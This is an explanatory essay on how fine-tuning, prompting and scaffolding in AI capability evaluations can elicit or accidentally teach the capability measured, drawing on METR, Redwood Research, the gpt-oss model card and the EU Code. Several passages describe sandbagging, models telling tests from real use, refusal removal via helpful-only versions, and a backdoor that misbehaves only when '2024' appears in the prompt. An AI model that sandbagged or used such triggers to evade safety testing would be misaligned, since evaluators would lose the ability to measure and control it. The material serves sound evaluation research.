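# How fine-tuning or scaffolding for an evaluation can create the capability it measures

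## Why evaluators change a model before testing it

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as how many programming problems it can solve or whether it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. Evaluators often train the model a little further before testing it, or put extra software around it, because an unmodified model tends to score below its real ability. These steps can also give the model an ability it did not have before, and the score alone does not show whether the ability was already there.

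### What there is to change

Developers build a large model in stages, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards.

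Fine-tuning takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations, which are worked examples of the output the trainer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones, as judged by human preferences or by an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Either method can update every weight in the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning needs fewer computing resources and typically trains a small add-on, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged.

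An evaluator can also affect a model's results without changing its weights. One way is to improve the prompt, which is the input the model receives, for example by including a solved problem of the same kind. Another is to add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions or repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator app, which improves a system's mathematics although the model's own arithmetic stays the same.

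What the public uses is the deployed system: a particular model version with its settings, tools and safeguards. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access. Any fine-tuning or scaffolding that an evaluator applies for the sake of a test is a modification, and the score after it minus the score before it is the uplift. (Biosecurity researchers use the same word differently. Their uplift studies compare people who work with an AI model against people who work without one.)

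A capability is what a system can do when given a task, while a tendency, or propensity, is what it is inclined to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this distinction mathematically. For capabilities, they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The chance is one half when θ equals b, and more ability never lowers it. A system can have too much of a tendency as well as too little, so for tendencies they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. This produces a hill-shaped curve, with success likely only in a band in the middle.

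A system can fail a test of a capability it has. For example, a question might offer a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). An overcautious system takes the 10 dollars and a reckless one goes for the 500, so both get the question wrong even if they can calculate the averages. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. Evaluators modify models mostly because they can observe only performance.

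### Four reasons to modify a model

The most ordinary reason is that a plain prompt doesn't bring out everything the model can do. Developers fine-tune their products to be helpful assistants in short conversations, but a test of dangerous capabilities may require the model to work alone for hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, 2024) expects most models to be poorly equipped for such work by default. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes, who founded METR, said that models give up on a task or ask the user a question when there is no user. She did not regard these failures as real limits on capability.

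The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the same view. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, better prompts, tools and scaffolds can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. AISI defines elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. That definition is too loose for this subject, because unlocking an ability differs from enhancing it. In the stricter sense, elicitation means bringing out a capability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

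Evaluators also change models to get around refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a model that could explain how to culture a pathogen may score zero on questions about it. Barnes pointed out that a model with some vague sense of being a nice AI might also do worse on an unpleasant task without openly refusing. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse, and switch off the safeguards that act while the model runs.

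A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its real capability on an evaluation, perhaps to avoid restrictions. In 2024 Barnes thought the models of the day were not good enough to scheme in this way, though she expected the worry to become more plausible. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. A model must be able to do this to sandbag strategically, but the ability is far from proof that models do so.

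Fine-tuning is the obvious remedy when a model may not show a capability it has. Barnes trusted demonstrations more than rewards because, if the training data show the task done well, every update pushes the model towards doing it, and a model could resist only through very elaborate control over its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning can fail because a model that never attempts the task never produces a success to reward. Researchers have tested such remedies, for example in *The Elicitation Game*, on models that show a capability only when given a password.

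The remaining reason is that other people can improve a model after its release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists new tools, better prompts and scaffolds among the cheap ways to do so. Fine-tuning can be cheap too: Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 training examples generated by a stronger model. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can remove safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall the model. An evaluator who considers this wants to know what the model could do after others modify it, and some argue that a fine-tuned model's score is a safe upper bound on that.

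### METR's guidelines and its test of them

METR tried to turn these concerns into a procedure in March 2024, when it published guidelines for capability elicitation, a suite of tasks and an example protocol for testing whether a model could do substantial harm on its own. The protocol divides the tasks into a development set and a test set. Evaluators fine-tune the model, rewrite its prompts and rework its scaffold until it does well on the development tasks. Then they run it on the test tasks, and only those results count. Under METR's practical criterion, evaluators can stop improving the model when another team could not rapidly and predictably raise its score on the test tasks. The evaluation therefore aims to measure the level that plausible later enhancement could reach, which may be well above what the model does at the time of testing.

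The split addresses a worry that Filan raised with Barnes. In an earlier test, METR's staff wanted to see whether GPT-4 could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and they hinted to the model that the worker might be useful. Filan asked how the testers knew they weren't supplying the capability they were trying to measure. Barnes said that this test was informal exploration, done without access to fine-tuning, and that the rigorous method is to tune on one set of tasks and score on another. She added that the test tasks should ideally differ from the development tasks about as much as the real world differs from the test tasks.

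Evaluators must also read the transcripts of failed runs and judge whether each failure was spurious. A failure is spurious if it comes from a fault in the task or the software, or from a weakness that a little more work would fix. METR acknowledges that its guidelines will overestimate a model if evaluators dismiss real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific, recognizable failure. The budget is around a month and a few million dollars. If a developer's own team finds no large gain in a month, METR counts that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will find one without a large effort, although the team may have missed a simple trick.

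In the same month, METR published an early measurement of how much elicitation adds in practice, using agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each agent was a model in a scaffold that let it repeatedly choose between using a tool and writing out a step of reasoning. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, from fixing a broken server to making rough numerical estimates, and kept them out of all its own development work. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task.

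With a simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and OpenAI's post-trained June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30% (±6). METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded figures, and found it comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR then made its own improvements, including more tools, revised prompts and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. These raised the score to 38% (±6), but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

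METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should test a model only after it has been competently fine-tuned to follow instructions and act as an agent, and that large gains are hard to achieve after that. The 26 points may be an overestimate, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Full access to the weights might also have yielded more than 8 points, since METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's online service, which probably used a parameter-efficient method. The proportions may differ for current models, because the models tested date from 2023, and Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

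### From 20 percent to 60

METR's experiment measured how much the score changed. A hypothetical case shows what it left open. A company sells an assistant for programmers, and an evaluator wants to know whether the underlying model can find security flaws. The test has 100 short programs with one flaw each, and the model must name the faulty line. The deployed model gets 20 right. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy on 2,000 solved examples, and the copy gets 60.

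Perhaps the deployed model could already find the flaws, but its post-training had led it to answer such requests with general advice about safe programming, and the 2,000 examples reversed that tendency. In that case, a customer might get the same result with a well-chosen prompt, so 60 better describes what the product can do.

Alternatively, the copy may have learned the skill from the examples. If they covered the same dozen common kinds of flaw as the test, the copy could have learned to recognize patterns that the deployed model misses under any prompt. The score of 60 would then be accurate for the copy, but not for the model customers use.

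The higher score could also come from the answer format. Suppose the scoring software accepts only a bare line number, and the deployed model identified the right line in 40 more programs but gave it in the middle of a paragraph. The fine-tuned copy learned to write the number alone, with no change in its understanding of security. A better scoring script would have given the deployed model a score of 60 without any training.

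The 2,000 examples might also include near-copies of the test programs with the variables renamed, and the copy might have memorized the answers. Bengio and colleagues use the term data contamination for training a model on questions from a benchmark (a standardized test) that evaluators later use to measure its capability. In that case, the score of 60 would overstate even the copy's capability, and on fresh programs its score might drop back to 20.

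A real uplift could easily be a mixture of these. Using separate development and test tasks deals with memorization if the two sets really differ. It does much less about teaching, because a skill that the model learns on the development tasks and carries over to the test tasks raises the score just as a hidden skill would. Barnes's answer was that a prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks is fair, since a developer could leave it in place permanently and "now you have your capable agent". That is reasonable as a statement about the agent, but customers learn little from it about a product that ships without the prompt.

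The 26-point gain in METR's experiment is open to the same doubt. Memorization is unlikely, because METR had kept the tasks out of its own work and believed they were absent from the pre-training data. But the simple scaffold required the model to write its actions in a fixed text format, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. METR's figures don't show how much of the rest came from abilities that OpenAI's post-training revealed and how much from abilities it taught.

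An evaluator can underestimate or overestimate what a product can do. Under-elicitation means missing a capability the product has, such as reporting a score of 20 when it can reach 60. The developer then releases the product without the safeguards it needs, and outsiders discover the capability later. *The Elicitation Game* notes that this has happened in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

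Capability induction occurs when an evaluator unintentionally teaches a model during an evaluation and mistakes the result for a measurement of what it could already do, such as by reporting a score of 60 for a product that can only reach 20. A company may then hold back a harmless product or pay for protection against a danger that does not exist, and anyone who uses the score to forecast progress starts from too high a baseline. To avoid this kind of unnecessary expense, METR advised that developers who cross a threshold of concern should, in many cases, pause and build better evaluations before they take costly measures.

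Barnes told Filan that, as far as she could see, a model fine-tuned on a reasonably large set of examples will usually do about as well on them as people do. An evaluator who trains a model enough will therefore often find the capability she was looking for. Barnes saw more value in the opposite result. If a dangerous task clearly requires some skill, and even examples made for the purpose fail to teach it, she would be much more confident that the model cannot do the task.

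## Which system the score is supposed to describe

Suppose the programming assistant's fine-tuned copy learned from its 2,000 training examples how to find security flaws. Whether 60 is the right score depends on who will use the model and what they can do to it. Customers who type questions into the product will get a model that scores close to 20. A criminal who obtains the weights and has 2,000 solved examples of his own may well get one that scores 60. An evaluator may want to measure any of at least four different systems, and a modification needed to measure one can make the score wrong for another.

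### Four possible targets

The most modest goal is to measure the deployed system in ordinary use, which matters to buyers and to anyone forecasting how a product will affect everyday work. The evaluator should use the model version, settings and tools that customers get, and the kind of prompts they write. She can still fix her scoring script, since a script that rejects correct answers misrepresents the product. If she adds a scaffold or fine-tunes a copy, she is measuring something customers don't have.

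A determined user has the same product but works much harder. He tries hundreds of prompts, builds his own scaffold, repeats failed attempts and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. An evaluator can do all of this too, but she can't find every jailbreak, so a helpful-only version is a fair substitute for a jailbroken model. Fine-tuning the model to be good at the dangerous task is harder to justify, because this user can't change the weights. Evaluators can still use such fine-tuning to check for sandbagging, provided it doesn't also teach the skill.

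Outsiders who have the weights can do their own fine-tuning, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them. The evaluator should then fine-tune as well. For this target, it matters much less whether she is eliciting or teaching a capability, since an outsider who teaches a model to plan an attack creates the same danger as one who uncovers a hidden skill. The score's relevance depends on whether outsiders could assemble similar data, computing power and expertise, because a score that relies on the developer's confidential data may describe a model that nobody else could make.

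The remaining target is the developer's own later versions. A developer that tests a model in March may ship better tools for it in June and a further-trained version in September. Eli and Joel, who studied such improvements for SaferAI, measure each one by how many times more training compute the developer would have needed to get the same performance without it. They point out that a system's capabilities rise over time as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning accumulate on the same base model. They call their estimates of the rate very rough and want experiments before anyone relies on them. A score that includes improvements nobody has shipped is a forecast, and the evaluator should label it as one. Evaluators who follow METR's guidelines make such a forecast, because they estimate the level that plausible later enhancement could reach.

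| Target | Modifications that fit it | What makes the score describe something else |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system in ordinary use | The product's own settings and tools, ordinary prompts, a corrected scoring script | Any fine-tuning, or a scaffold or helpful-only version that customers can't get |
| The same system with a determined user | Better prompts, home-made scaffolds, repeated attempts, a helpful-only version as a stand-in for jailbreaks | Fine-tuning that teaches the tested skill, unless the developer offers fine-tuning to customers |
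| Weights that outsiders can fine-tune | Fine-tuning and scaffolding within outsiders' plausible means | Data, methods or computing power that no outsider could match |
| The developer's own later versions | Improvements the developer could plausibly ship before the next evaluation | Presenting the result as a measurement of today's product |

Training on the test's own questions is out of place in every row.

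### The upper-bound argument

An evaluator might hope to avoid choosing a target by pushing the model as hard as she can and reporting the highest score she gets. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The evaluator's training works at least as well as anyone else's.
2. Nobody else has more data or computing power.
3. If the evaluator can induce a capability, others can induce it too.

The conclusion is that the score after modification bounds the risk.

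If the evaluator has the best training and the most resources, no one else can get a higher score out of the model than the evaluator gets after modifying it. This alone makes the evaluator's score an upper bound. If others can also induce the same capability, their best score won't be much lower, so the bound is close to the real risk.

In the example, E is 60. If outsiders have better methods than the evaluator, O might be 75, and she has missed a danger. If outsiders can't fine-tune the model at all, O might be 20. Then 60 is still an upper bound on O, but a loose one, and she could have reported an upper bound of 100 without running the test.

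### When an evaluator's effort bounds everyone else's

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines the claim about the evaluator's training at length. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways into a program) the model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator builds a test task that resembles the harm, gets the best performance she can from the model on that task, and extrapolates from the result.

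She may be trying to bound two different things. One is what people could do with the model, in which case a team of testers stands in for the attackers. Redwood Research judges whether the team is adequate by comparing its labor and skill with theirs. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The team is weaker than the open-source community as a whole, but it can read the same published methods that the terrorists can.

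This comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could ever find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose methods keep improving. If the model runs on the developer's secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods advance and react to a worse result. A developer that publishes the weights can't correct for later results this way, so it has to forecast how methods will improve.

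The premise about data and computing power therefore holds only for a limited time, and it also depends on the attacker. A large AI company surely has more of both than a lone terrorist, but it may not have more relevant data than a state weapons program, which could hold laboratory records that no AI company can get.

The evaluator may also want to bound what the model itself might do in deployment but didn't do in the test, for instance because it was sandbagging. Redwood Research is more worried about "boring failures" than about a model that cleverly resists training. A model trained on human demonstrations learns human strategies, which may not be its best ones. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model that imitated those people might do worse than one using its own methods.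 Training on human grades can also fall short, because graders can't reward skill they don't recognize, and the model may learn to exploit their mistakes instead.

Other failures come from the training process. Demonstrations of expert work are expensive, and a handful may be too few. Some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, might emerge without training on tasks that long, and an evaluator may then have no way to train a model to show them. If a model avoids a promising strategy during reinforcement learning, Redwood Research suggests having people propose the strategy and check that the model follows it. Redwood is more hopeful about plain sandbagging, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model should learn from few examples, just as a few examples are enough to remove refusals.

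If the training tasks differ too much from the test tasks, a model may keep sandbagging, but if they are nearly identical, training may create the capability being measured. For example, an evaluator might train a model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others, including secret cooperation between AI systems. The model might sandbag only on secret cooperation because that is the task that matters strategically, and training on the first five would never correct this. The evaluator could instead choose training tasks closer to the test. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that must evade safety testing by misbehaving only when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. If an evaluator trains a model directly on that task, she learns almost nothing from its success, because even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to do it.

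A developer can avoid the dilemma by showing through other means that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research argues that prompting a helpful-only model is then probably enough, without fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. The evidence could be that the model can't devise a sandbagging strategy when asked, that its scores fit the trend from earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. When Redwood Research wrote the post, it found that models could barely reason about such deception. Developers need to check this again for each new model, especially now that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

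### Closed models

The premise that others can induce whatever the evaluator induces is weakest for closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers can only send prompts, so they can't repeat the fine-tuning that raised the assistant's score from 20 to 60. They could add solved examples to the prompt, but the evaluator can test the deployed model the same way. The resulting score would be a better estimate of what a determined customer can achieve than the fine-tuned copy's score.

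The premise becomes plausible again if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service, or if someone steals the weights. An evaluator can cover both possibilities by reporting the fine-tuned score separately, instead of giving a single headline figure of 60, and saying which event it assumes. The risk from theft depends on both how likely the theft is and what the thief could do afterwards.

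### False alarms and precaution

Critics of this kind of testing can object that overestimates also do harm. A company may withhold products needlessly, pay for protection it does not need, and turn away honest security researchers. Repeated false alarms could also make its staff slower to believe a real one.

Someone who favors precaution can reply that a missed danger can do far more harm than an unnecessary restriction. Let p be the probability that the product really has the capability, M the harm from missing it and F the harm from a false alarm. Restricting the product does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. If p is 5%, a missed danger has to do more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. A model that might help someone cause an epidemic easily meets that condition, but an assistant that might spot common programming mistakes probably doesn't.

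OpenAI follows this reasoning. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as past a threshold when the company was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. OpenAI did so in August 2026 with Astra, a forthcoming model. After a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at Critical, the highest level in its scheme.

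Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and that monitoring required additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, so precaution alone doesn't explain this burden. But OpenAI bore it while its evidence about Astra was still preliminary.

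Precaution is a good guide to acting on an uncertain result, but it doesn't help find p, which depends on what the modification added. A company that restricted every product whose fine-tuned copy succeeded would restrict far too many. Barnes's point that failure is more informative than success applies here. OpenAI similarly writes that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, although passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it.

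### gpt-oss, a case for fine-tuning

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could then fine-tune them, so testing only the unmodified models would not have shown what modified versions could do. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that rigorous testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

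Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model before its release to find out how dangerous outsiders could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or in cyberattacks.

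One comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The other was with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models already available from other developers. The comparison with o3 bears on how dangerous gpt-oss could become, while the comparison with open models shows how much its release would add to what attackers already had. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 to stand in for what an adversary could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

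Fine-tuning made a large difference to some of the biology results. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, whereas the fine-tuned copy scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. An evaluator who had tested only the released model would have reported its refusals as a lack of ability. The fine-tuned copy was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

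The fine-tuned copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On those, the copy did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned copy improved slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Three other ways of raising the scores added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. That many attempts might be practical against a private copy of some software but would be hard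 to hide on a live system.

The researchers explain the contrast by attributing most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and adding web browsing. The original model never refused the cyber tests, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts. The model's failures were mostly general, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up on a good approach too soon. Much of the biology improvement therefore seems to come from elicitation and tool access, though the researchers also credit some of it to increased biological capability. They didn't need to separate these causes for weights that outsiders can fine-tune.

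Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to attackers without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models is more persuasive than it first appears, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the competitors. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was relative to them. Where a competitor still matched it, the case that the release added little is strong. The same evidence is weaker support for the absolute upper bound. OpenAI used its most effective training methods, but the researchers acknowledge that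 their training data were small and patchy, that their scaffolds were simple, and that further pre-training might add more. Outsiders also have unlimited time to improve on the result. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually push open models past the High threshold, so the researchers advise developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, and SecureBio's outside tests covered only biology.

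### The EU Code and the companies' frameworks

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets duties for the developers that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which summarizes the relevant appendix, signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" and minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These methods can include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, better prompts and more computation at the time of use. Under the rules as summarized, a developer that publishes weights has a clear reason to fine-tune. A developer that sells a closed chat product has less reason to, because its users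 could never fine-tune the model themselves and its methods are supposed to match what they could do.

OpenAI also ties its testing to the attacker. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that come close to the most that the kind of attacker OpenAI worries about could get out of the version it intends to deploy. Evaluators therefore use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The effort should also fit the access that outsiders will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it published its governance framework in May 2026, but it announced in August that it would revise the older document.

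The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI's staff use them. Opening an existing model to fine-tuning or publishing its weights can require a new assessment, because the old one may no longer apply. OpenAI can also choose to test an unfinished version if it expects severe risk during development. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public.

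OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. This is compatible with Redwood Research's definition, which applies to a fixed deployment. The same score can be an upper bound on what users can get from the current product and a lower bound on what people will get from the model in two years.

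Anthropic relies more on argument than on tests specified in advance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, states that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong case for safety at each threshold. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, they should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". For new kinds of weapon, the case should hold against well-funded teams with recent PhDs, including teams that use stolen or modified weights. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

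Anthropic's wording groups together a determined user and a thief who has the weights, but the two cases require different evidence. A fine-tuned copy's score is directly relevant to the thief, and is relevant to the user only if the model already had the capability before the evaluator trained it.

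## Eliciting a capability and teaching one

The same model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth, so saying that it already had a capability before an evaluator trained it can mean several things. People who debate this rely on at least four definitions of having a capability, which conflict in some of the cases that matter most to evaluators.

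### Four accounts of having a capability

On the prompting account, a model has a capability if some prompt gets the unmodified model to do the task reliably. Chess shows how much can depend on the prompt. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT, which had been mocked for its illegal moves, could play with the right prompt. A correction to the post adds that a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, plays consistently legal moves at a rating of around 1800 to 2000, the level of a strong club player.

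If every prompt counts, this account attributes capabilities to models that lack them. If we tell the programming assistant in the prompt that the flaw is on line 14, it will answer "line 14" even if it can't find flaws itself.

The trying account deals with this problem. Philosophers often analyze a person's ability as what she would achieve if she tried. Similarly, a model has a capability if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was attempting the task. An evaluator can test for this from the outside, so "attempting" needn't imply intentions. The model's answer should change if she moves the flaw to line 30, but not if she only renames the variables. A model that copies "14" from the prompt fails this test. The account also makes sense of refusals, because a model trained to refuse attempts the task less often but may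 succeed just as often when it does attempt it.

Fine-tuning produces a second model with different weights, so that model's success is only indirect evidence about the original. The mechanism account gives a reason to accept this evidence. It holds that pre-training has already built the internal machinery for many tasks, and that a little fine-tuning connects new requests to that machinery. Building new machinery should take far more training. Evaluation scores can't confirm this account, because they don't show what happens inside the network.

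The information account distinguishes eliciting a capability from teaching one by how much information the training data had to supply. A few examples that show which task the evaluator means supply very little, while thousands that convey a method may supply a lot. Excess description length (EDL) measures this amount in bits.

### Cases that separate the accounts

If training only gets the assistant to write just a line number instead of a paragraph, the change is elicitation by every definition, because an instruction in the prompt could have done the same.

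They also agree when an example clears up an ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to "arrange" lists of words and accepts only lists ordered by word length. The model arranges them alphabetically and scores zero. One solved example then raises its score to nearly 100%, because the model could already sort by length and the example showed which rule the evaluator meant. If eight rules were equally likely beforehand, the example supplied three bits of information, as much as three yes-or-no answers.

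Explaining new notation to a model is harder to classify as eliciting or teaching. A model that multiplies well needs to be told that an invented symbol stands for multiplication, but one sentence in the prompt is enough. The unmodified model might also write working programs in an unpublished programming language if its prompt included a 200-page manual. Under the prompting account, it would then have the capability. Under the information account, the model learned a good deal from the manual, and it matters little whether that information came through the prompt or through fine-tuning. An evaluator interested in ordinary customers should ask whether they would have the manual.

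The accounts also differ on tasks that combine two known skills. Say a model can trace where a user's input goes in a program and can recognize a dangerous command, but never combines the two skills to find a flaw. If a prompt that lists the two steps fixes this, the prompting account implies that the model already had the capability. If every prompt fails but training on 50 examples works, the trying account implies that the original model lacked the capability, since it attempted the task and failed. Someone who holds the mechanism account could reply that the model already had both skills and training merely joined them. But almost any new skill is made of older ones, so if that reply applies to every combination, training would almost never count as teaching a new capability.

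Small improvements at each step of a task can also look like a new skill. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

Memorized answers don't count as a capability under the trying account, because the model would give the same answer even if the evaluator moved the flaw. The information account also distinguishes them from a general method, since they may take up many bits but don't help with new programs. But if the model memorized the test during pre-training, a little fine-tuning may elicit the stored answers, and the evaluator may mistake them for a hidden skill.

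### The same chess games in two formats

A chess experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model, provides some evidence against the mechanism account. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* compared two ways of presenting the same moves. One put all the moves so far in a single block of standard chess notation, and the other presented them one at a time, as alternating messages between the user and the model. A human player could switch between the two formats with almost no practice.

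Before fine-tuning, even prompts that nearly always produced output formatted as a chess move had illegal-move rates ranging from roughly 5% to a little over 25%. A separate copy of the model was then fine-tuned on good moves for each prompt. After that, wording made little difference among the single-block prompts, and the copies trained on them often chose the same moves. The copies trained on prompts split into separate messages still made more illegal moves. None of the fine-tuned copies matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made an illegal move about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

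*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) rejects the mechanism account because such a small change of format shouldn't have mattered much if fine-tuning only had to connect a request to a chess mechanism the model already had. Commenters thought that went too far. They pointed out that more training might have closed the gap, that OpenAI's online service probably trained only a small adapter, and that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation. One of them suggested the post's current title, which is narrower than the original.

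The narrower claim is better supported. The model may have the machinery for chess but use it mainly with the notation in which it learned the game. If so, fine-tuning on separate messages did not fully elicit the capability. Failure after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence that a capability is missing when the evaluator has tried only one format.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training mainly gives it the right style and format. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To support it, they fine-tuned a model on LIMA, a dataset of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and found that the model could compete with leading chatbots. If the hypothesis were true in general, evaluators could treat nearly all light fine-tuning as elicitation.

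Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that conversation is an unusually favorable test because it rewards style. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 solved school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the test problems right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the LIMA copy's answers better 84.4% of the time, which shows that a judge that rewards a helpful tone can hide a threefold difference in accuracy.

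They also varied the number of examples. With 100, the model had mostly learned the expected layout, which breaks a problem into smaller questions and ends with the answer. Its reasoning and arithmetic kept improving with 1,000 examples and then with the full 7,500. Across mathematics, programming and other tasks, accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

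Their results show that improvement continues after the format is right, but the later improvement may not all be teaching. A base model may already reason correctly once in 20 attempts, and the extra examples may make it do so most of the time. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found a similar division between form and reasoning in a one-billion-parameter model. A little supervised training on form alone taught the model the expected structure, and its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new.

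### Many attempts as a test of what was there

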